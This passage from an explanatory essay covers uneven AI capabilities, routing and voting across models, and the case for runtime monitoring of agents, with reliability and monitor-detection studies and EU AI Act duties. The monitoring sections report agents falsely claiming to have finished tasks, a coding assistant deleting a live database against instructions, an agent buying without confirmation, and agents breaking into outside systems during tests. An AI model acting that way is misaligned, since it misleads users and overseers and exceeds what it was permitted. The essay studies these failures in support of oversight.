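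The model matters as well as the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a large improvement. Even with OpenAI's settings, Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games. Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard, but this is a vendor's test of its own product.

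### Sending each task to the best model

If models have different strengths, a program called a router can send each task to the one that does it best. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 294 questions of seven types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran the test twice and counted an answer only if the model was right both times. The best single model answered 245 questions correctly for $7.69 per run. Routing with a fixed table that assigned a model to each combination of task type and language raised the score to 262 and lowered the cost to $3.33. Choosing the best model for every question with hindsight would have given 274.

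Routing requires knowing each model's profile, and Lee's results show how hard that is to measure. Repeating the test with identical settings changed 5.37% of the results. Five different models came first, depending on the scoring rule and the language. Lee also built the table from the same questions used to score it, with only 14 questions per combination, so it would probably do worse on new questions.

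Larger tests have found smaller gains. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares routers for 33 models on 21 datasets and finds that several, including commercial ones, don't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
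| Best model for each question, chosen with hindsight | 91.6 |

Here, knowing which model is best on each dataset closes only about a fifth of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model. In Lee's test, knowing the task type could close 21 questions of a 29-question gap, or nearly three quarters.

Luck may explain part of this difference. With 33 models, at least one will often guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and picking the best model for each question in hindsight counts that guess as a success. Counting only answers that are right twice removes some of these guesses. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a related effect on 79 graduate-level science questions. Each question had at least one model that got it right when multiple-choice options were given, but without the options, all the models failed on the same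 ten questions. A better router may therefore help much less than it appears.

### Combining several answers

A system can instead ask several models and take the majority answer, which doesn't require knowing their capability profiles. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Voting can also be less accurate than the best model alone when the models differ in quality. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, even with independent errors, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the best one.

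No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, the system's accuracy can be at most

1 − β

Chen measured β at 5.2% for 67 models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, so the limit was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, and ordinary voting didn't come close to closing this gap. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority answer averaged 2 points below the accuracy of the group's best member on an easier mix of questions and 10 points below on a harder set. When Chen combined models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

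Voting among models helps less when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one of 15 models. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a small gain from combining 17 models that answer questions about images, from 86.29% for the best model to 86.70%. Five of the 17 belonged to one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and models from the same family sometimes outvoted the best model when it was right.

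### Can models with different strengths have better ideas together?

Voting needs a single right answer, but *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* tests combinations of models on open-ended questions. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote 155 questions across six sciences, including one about how to deliver gene-editing machinery into specific types of cell. A model gives ideas one at a time until an idea is incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score is the number of acceptable ideas. OpenAI's o1-mini judges coherence and novelty, and a measure of text similarity also checks novelty.

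The researchers tested 19 base models in 30 variants. The best was a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering, with about 35 ideas per question. It was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed-matter physics but less well in nanoscience. The researchers then combined models in several ways.

| Combination | How it works | Result |
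|---|---|---|
| Router | Sends each field's questions to the model that scored highest in that field | Matched or beat the best single model in every field |
| Top-5 | The five best models take turns and see all earlier ideas; better models get more turns | Beat every single model |
| Top-5 Vendors | The same, but with five models from different companies | Fell below the best single model |
| Top-5-Parallel | All five propose an idea at every step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picks one | Scored highest overall |

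The router's result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose its models using scores on the same questions. The success of Top-5 and the failure of Top-5 Vendors are more informative. As in Chen's experiments, variety didn't make up for weaker members. Top-5-Parallel had the highest score in nearly every field, but it generated five candidates for each idea. A fairer comparison would let the best single model propose five candidates too.

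The score also counts ideas without testing whether they would work. Ideas from different models may just differ more in wording and subject, which would make a run last longer without improving the science.

### Do models need coded knowledge?

Vinay Chaudhri, a computer scientist who works on knowledge representation, argues that models need explicit knowledge, meaning facts and rules coded in a form that a program can apply. This could make a system's abilities more even because a coded rule works equally well on every case it covers. A program with the rules of the 15 puzzle would have no special trouble with a board one move from the solution, where Bhatia's model failed.

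But models have achieved a great deal without hand-built rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and credits the company's work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This is strong evidence that high ability doesn't require people to code the knowledge first. It is weaker evidence about how even a model's abilities are, since a model can solve research problems and still fail at something easy.

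The experiments with code support a narrower version of Chaudhri's argument. Writing a solution as a program made arithmetic much more reliable, even though the model wrote the program itself. The choice of formal language hardly mattered, since overall accuracy was 95.0% with Python and 94.6% with Lean.

Astra also wrote its own rules for the puzzle games. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded object positions and the order of moves in a compact, algebra-like shorthand. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Explicit rules therefore seem useful, but people don't always have to supply them.

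Some weaknesses are hard to fix with rules. A developer could have given Fable 5.2 a page limit for Mollick's research paper, but a rule for choosing which pages to cut would be much harder to code.

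## Does the remaining unevenness make runtime monitoring of agents necessary?

Developers can use tools and other models to make up for weaknesses they know about. A runtime monitor is one proposed safeguard against weaknesses that nobody has found yet. It is a person, program or model that checks an agent's actions during a task and can halt or correct it. Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, argues that many of the most damaging failures begin after an agent has started work, when it drifts off its task, runs out of room for its history or builds on a bad result from a tool. Reading a log afterwards can explain such a failure but can't undo it.

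Cruz offers reasons rather than measurements. The claim that unevenness makes monitoring necessary depends on five premises:

1. Agents still have weak spots.
2. Tests before release can't find all of them.
3. An agent's errors take effect before anyone reviews the result.
4. A monitor can catch the errors in time.
5. Cheaper safeguards, such as narrow permissions or a check of the final result, aren't enough.

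None of the experiments on data, rewards or architecture removed every weak spot, so the first premise is well supported. The other four premises are less certain.

### Can tests find the weak spots before release?

An agent can have a weakness so rare that ordinary tests will probably miss it. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, the chance that 130 test runs include no such mistake is 0.999¹³⁰, or 88%. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A company that gave the agent a million tasks should expect about 1,000 of these mistakes. Tests drawn mostly from areas the training data covers well can also miss more common mistakes, as Gans's model implies.

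*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists five assumptions of ordinary software testing that agents violate. Testers usually assume that a program does the same thing each time, that parts which work separately will also work together, that someone can write down exactly what the program should do, that its surroundings stay much the same, and that a program which was correct at release remains so. An agent may take a different route on each run, and its behaviour can change as its memory fills up or a website it uses changes. Of the 262 papers the study classified, 105 were mainly about agents' behaviour and only 14 about whether test results stay valid over time, though these counts don't measure how serious each problem is.

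An AI agent's performance can depend on its surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude ran a small vending machine in the company's offices for a month and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to staff who asked. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", and the shop did much better. But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic already knew that people could talk Claude into bad deals, but the second office trial made this weakness look smaller than it was.

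The second premise therefore holds, at least for rare failures and new environments. Tests can still find common weaknesses, which matters a great deal for monitoring.

### How reliable are current agents?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from success because an average success rate can hide inconsistency from run to run. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves airline customers, for example by changing bookings or issuing refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

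Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data the tools returned. They calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Property | Meaning | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result each time | Low in every model |
| Robustness | Faults and rewording don't lower its success | Most models cope well with faults, but many are still sensitive to rewording |
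| Predictability | Its stated confidence matches its results | Confidence is closer to the true success rate than before, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | It rarely breaks rules, and never badly | The newest models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

For a task that an agent completes in a share p of its runs, the consistency of its results is

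(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The average over all tasks separates the two kinds of clock reader described at the start. A model that reads the same half of the clock faces correctly every time and always fails on the other half would score 1. A model with an even chance on every face would score close to 0 over many runs, but with only five runs per face it would average 0.2, because some faces would look consistent by luck.

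A capability profile is less useful when an agent performs inconsistently. If an agent fails a task on one run in five, even a perfect profile gives only the failure rate and can't be used to predict which runs will fail, so something has to detect each failure when it happens. Inconsistency on the same task is therefore a reason to monitor agents, but it is a separate problem from unevenness across tasks.

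Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved faster. The study covers only these two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so its results might not hold for other tasks.

They left safety out of the average because severe failures are rare. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Their separate safety score is

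1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. Even this score can hide the danger. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a severe one in 1% of tasks. One has to look at the two parts separately, which Rabanser and colleagues also report.

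*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about accuracy. A system that is right 87% of the time may be dependable on routine cases and fail on the complex ones, where mistakes are most serious. For example, if nine cases in ten are routine, it could get 95% of those right and only 15% of the others. The average mostly reflects the routine cases because they are so common.

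### How much could a monitor help?

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. An agent gets 47 of the steps right 99% of the time and the other three right 70% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes the whole task with probability

0.99⁴⁷ × 0.70³ = 0.62 × 0.34 = 21%

Now suppose a monitor catches and repairs 80% of the failures at each step it checks, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the steps that went well. A weak step that it checks then succeeds 94% of the time (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80), and a strong one 99.8% of the time. The next table shows how the results depend on which steps the monitor checks.

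| Steps checked | Task success | Failures caught per run | False alarms per run | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0 | 0 | |
| Three at random | 23% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 69% |
| The three weak ones | 52% | 0.72 | 0.11 | 13% |
| The 47 strong ones | 31% | 0.38 | 2.33 | 86% |
| All 50 | 76% | 1.10 | 2.43 | 69% |

Checking the three weak steps raises the success rate by 31 percentage points. Checking the other 47 adds another 24 points but produces more than twenty times as many false alarms. A developer who knows the agent's profile can therefore get more than half of the benefit from 6% of the checks. Without that knowledge, a developer who picks three steps at random gets almost no benefit.

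The profile also helps determine how to respond to an alarm. On a weak step, an alarm is correct 87% of the time, so it makes sense to stop the agent. On a strong step, it is correct only 14% of the time, and a person who had to investigate every alarm would soon learn to ignore them. The monitor is equally accurate on both kinds of step, but the agent fails far less often on strong ones, so a larger share of the alarms there are false.

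However, the agent needs monitoring because its average error rate over a long task leads to a low success rate, not because it is uneven. An even agent with the same average would get each step right 97.3% of the time and complete the task 25% of the time, hardly more often than the uneven one. With a monitor on all 50 steps, its success rate would also reach 76%. Unevenness mainly affects which steps a monitor should check.

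The monitor would still be useful without the weak spots. If better training raised the success rate on the three weak steps to 99%, the agent would complete the task 61% of the time without any monitor, which is better than monitoring only the weak steps. Monitoring all 50 steps as well would raise the completion rate to 90%.

The example treats steps as independent, but a mistake at one step can make later ones harder, or a later step can reveal and correct it. The example also assumes that false alarms take time but do no harm, and that a monitor can repair most of the errors it catches.

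### How well do monitors detect errors?

Measured rates vary widely, even within one study. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared several monitors on agents that gather figures with tools and report a total. A statistical monitor learned the patterns of healthy runs, such as the agent's wording, tool choices and tool errors, and raised an alarm when a run departed from them. Fixed checks recalculated the total from the tool results, and another checked whether the agent had made every required call. In a separate test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether runs had gone wrong.

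| Monitor | Failed runs caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17% |
| Fixed check of the total | 60% | 0% |
| Fixed checks of the total and the required calls | 96% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 55% | 5% |

These false-alarm rates are per run, whereas the rate in the 50-step example is per step. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, 92% of flawless 50-step runs would trigger at least one.

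Dubey designed the fixed checks after looking at failures in the same runs, so their results in the table are too favourable. On 120 new runs, the two checks together still caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. They work so well because the right total can be calculated from the tool results. No such check exists for whether a research paper is too long, and Dubey concedes that a wrong but plausible number in a tool's output can't be detected without an outside reference.

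The judge and the statistical monitor missed different kinds of failure. The judge caught all 21 runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which a tool had returned corrupted content. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-content runs on the same corpus. Monitors therefore have uneven profiles too, and combining two kinds can help if their strengths differ.

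A statistical monitor also needs retraining for each new agent. When Dubey trained one on an agent that used a Qwen model and applied it to a similar agent with a Llama model, it did no better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. It worked well again after retraining on the Llama agent. A company that replaces its model would need new examples of healthy runs before it could rely on the monitor. The agents in these tests mostly used small models, so the rates may not hold for the best models.

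Simple rules can work badly if they are slightly wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests rules for stopping an agent before it answers. One rule stopped runs after a second tool error, and 85% of those runs would have ended in a wrong answer, compared with 56% of runs overall. Another rule stopped any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. Only 24% of those answers were wrong, so stopping runs at random would have worked better. The rule did badly partly because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as data. Dubey used a similar rule for amounts of money only, and it flagged none of 25 healthy runs.

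False alarms are also a problem for monitors that enforce formal rules. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a finding that such monitors catch most attacks in recorded runs but flag 29.3% of harmless runs.

### Does a monitor leave time to act?

Detection prevents harm only if it comes early enough. Dubey also examined AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs that another group assembled. Of its 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of going wrong, and only 7% continued for nine or more. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the statistical monitor detected 4.8% of the failures.

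There may be more time to intervene than this suggests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 95 failed runs by teams of agents and finds that mistakes often occurred before the step that human reviewers had called decisive. Most of the runs already contained evidence that could have been used to stop them. In a third of the runs, something detected a fault, but the response never removed its effects. AI tools annotated the runs, so people still need to confirm the figures. If the figures are right, acting on a detected fault is harder than detecting it.

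In Dubey's repair experiment, when a check failed, the software returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Rerunning the agent without any comment rescued 16% of 55 failed runs. Telling it which check had failed rescued 45%, and giving it more detail, sometimes including the correct total, didn't improve on that. Over all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%, and the repairs didn't break any correct runs. Retrying didn't help when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result.

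This is a large gain, but the repair rate is well below the 80% in the 50-step example. In that example, a monitor that repaired 45% of failures at every step would raise success to 45%, compared with 76% at the 80% repair rate.

Monitoring after a run can reveal faults in the system, though too late to prevent their effects. Boston and colleagues tested this on a system that reads documents for a financial audit. They ran it on 120 sets of documents, 100 of which contained one planted error each, and on clean versions of those 100 for comparison, making 220 runs. The system had two known faults. It read every type of document as an invoice, and it compared each document with others it had not received.

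Their monitors produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules sent the 243 more serious ones to people, which cut the number to review 43-fold. But 220 of those came from stray files that the test simulator had wrongly counted as documents, leaving 23. The monitors did detect that the system was misreading documents, but their findings looked the same whether or not a set contained a planted error, because the system's own faults hid any difference.

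Boston and colleagues conclude that companies should deploy monitoring early, because the faults it reveals first are the ones that most need fixing. That is reasonable, but their test is weak evidence that deployed agents need monitoring. Its clearest success was finding faults that the researchers already knew about, which an ordinary test before release could also have found.

### Can one model monitor another?

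A language model can read any kind of task, which is useful in a monitor, but models tend to share errors. A monitor with the same weak spots as the agent would be least effective where the agent fails most often. Suppose the monitor in the 50-step example still repairs 80% of failures on the strong steps but only 20% on the weak ones. Checking all 50 steps would then raise success to 40% instead of 76%.

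In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that report finishing a task when they haven't, a failure that should be easy to recognise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by agents using eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% were false claims of success.

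Five models then judged a sample of these runs. Advani scored each judge by how often it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best judge scored 0.64. A simple classifier that looks for words and phrases common in false successes scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't trained on.

The judges seem to have relied on confident language. They rated runs that ended with phrases such as "successfully processed" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. Giving them the full task specification didn't help. Similar judges also did poorly when they saw only an agent's sequence of actions with no closing message, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation.

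One of Advani's comparisons exaggerates the classifier's advantage over the judges. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs in its test could find at most 22% of the false successes. The accuracy figures above don't depend on this proportion, and the classifier scores higher on those too.

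The classifier isn't ready to act alone either. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. Newer models may do better than the judges tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results don't show that the judges failed because they shared the agents' weaknesses. To test that, researchers would have to compare judges from the agent's own model family with unrelated judges of equal ability.

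### Do cheaper safeguards suffice?

Deployers can often choose whether someone reviews an agent's work before its errors take effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people usually review a coding assistant's work before using it, which has let these assistants become popular despite their mistakes. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful when someone reviews its work but unacceptable when no one does. The third premise therefore holds for agents that work alone, such as those that issue refunds, but not for many others.

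Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do without anyone having to detect an error. For example, an airline could stop its agent from issuing refunds above $200, and the limit would apply even if the error came from a weakness nobody had anticipated. But it wouldn't prevent the agent from issuing many small refunds to the wrong people.

Reversible actions help only if someone notices the mistake. A customer who hears that a refund is on its way has no immediate reason to complain, and the agent may close the case before the customer notices a problem. Saved copies of an agent's work can also contain the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that returning to a recent saved point would have helped in few of its 95 failures, because the faults had arisen early. Reversibility therefore works best with some form of checking.

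Asking a person to approve certain steps is a form of runtime monitoring that takes little effort if the steps are few. A developer should choose those steps by expected damage, which is the chance of failure multiplied by its cost, rather than by the capability profile alone. A step that fails 30% of the time and costs $10 to fix has an expected cost of $3. A payment that goes wrong 1% of the time and loses $10,000 has an expected cost of $100, so it should require approval first, even though it is one of the agent's strong steps.

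Approval also depends on the person's attention. Morris and colleagues warn that people impressed by an agent's strengths may overestimate its other abilities and trust it too much. Someone who has watched an agent get 47 steps right may approve the next one without reading it. Unevenness could therefore make human review less effective, though Morris and colleagues offer no measurements.

Checking the final result can be very effective if the check uses facts rather than the agent's own account. Dubey's best method recalculated a total and confirmed that the agent had made the required calls, rather than checking whether each step looked normal. In Advani's airline and shop tasks, where only the agent could change the records, the agent falsely claimed success in nearly half of all failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect and change things, the share was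 only 3%. Independent verification by the customer may explain the difference, but only one set of tasks allowed it, and that set also differed from the others in other ways.

The fifth premise therefore fails for many tasks, because there is little need to watch every step if a program can verify the result before it takes effect. The case for runtime monitoring is stronger for agents whose actions take effect at once, can't easily be undone and have no exact check, such as an agent that gives advice to the public. Even then, a company can instead leave the task to people until the agent is good enough.

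### Capable agents that exceed their instructions

Besides making mistakes, an agent may competently do something it has no permission to do, which is another reason to monitor it. Rabanser and colleagues mention two cases from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. The researchers count both as reliability failures, but neither seems to reflect a lack of skill at the action itself.

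OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests in 2026. Breaking into a system takes considerable ability, so a more even capability profile would not have removed the danger.

Such actions call for monitoring even if an agent has no weak spots. The monitor must also be of a different kind, because checks for wrong totals or repeated tool errors might miss a skilful but forbidden action. Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's. High reliability scores therefore can't justify removing oversight.

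### Would a more even agent be safer?

Making an agent's abilities more even should reduce accidents, but it may also make the agent better at carrying out harmful plans. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven agent may lack the range of skills to complete a complex plan across several fields by itself. It would need people to fill the gaps, and they would have a chance to notice and stop it. This protection may disappear as the agent's weakest abilities improve.

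The same arithmetic applies if the 50-step task is harmful. Raising the success rate on three weak steps from 70% to 99% nearly triples the chance of completing the task, from 21% to 61%, although the average success rate per step rises by less than two percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at the average, or only at the agent's best abilities, could miss most of this increase in risk. To find out whether an agent could complete such a task, the evaluator would have to test the weak steps too.

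Weak spots are unreliable protection, however. A person with bad intentions could do the three steps the agent is weak at and leave the other 47 to it. Tools or a second model with different strengths could also fill the gaps. An uneven agent may also be dangerous by accident. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that is exceptional at coding or science but has little awareness of context, which might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

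Morris and colleagues call for research on which effect is larger. Until there are results, a developer who makes an agent's capabilities more even has no good reason to assume that the agent needs less supervision.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires oversight of some AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that most of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. This class covers certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems for use in eight listed areas, including education and the administration of justice.

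The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them during use and stop them if necessary. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor how they operate. The Act doesn't require an automatic monitor that checks every action. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these rules suit agents, because companies deploy agents to work with little human involvement. They also argue that occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee agents effectively or intervene when necessary. Some sectors have further rules, and Mirto and colleagues note that the EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

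A system's legal class depends on its intended use, not on how even its abilities are. The provider of an agent for marking school exams would have the same duties whether the agent's abilities were perfectly even or very uneven.
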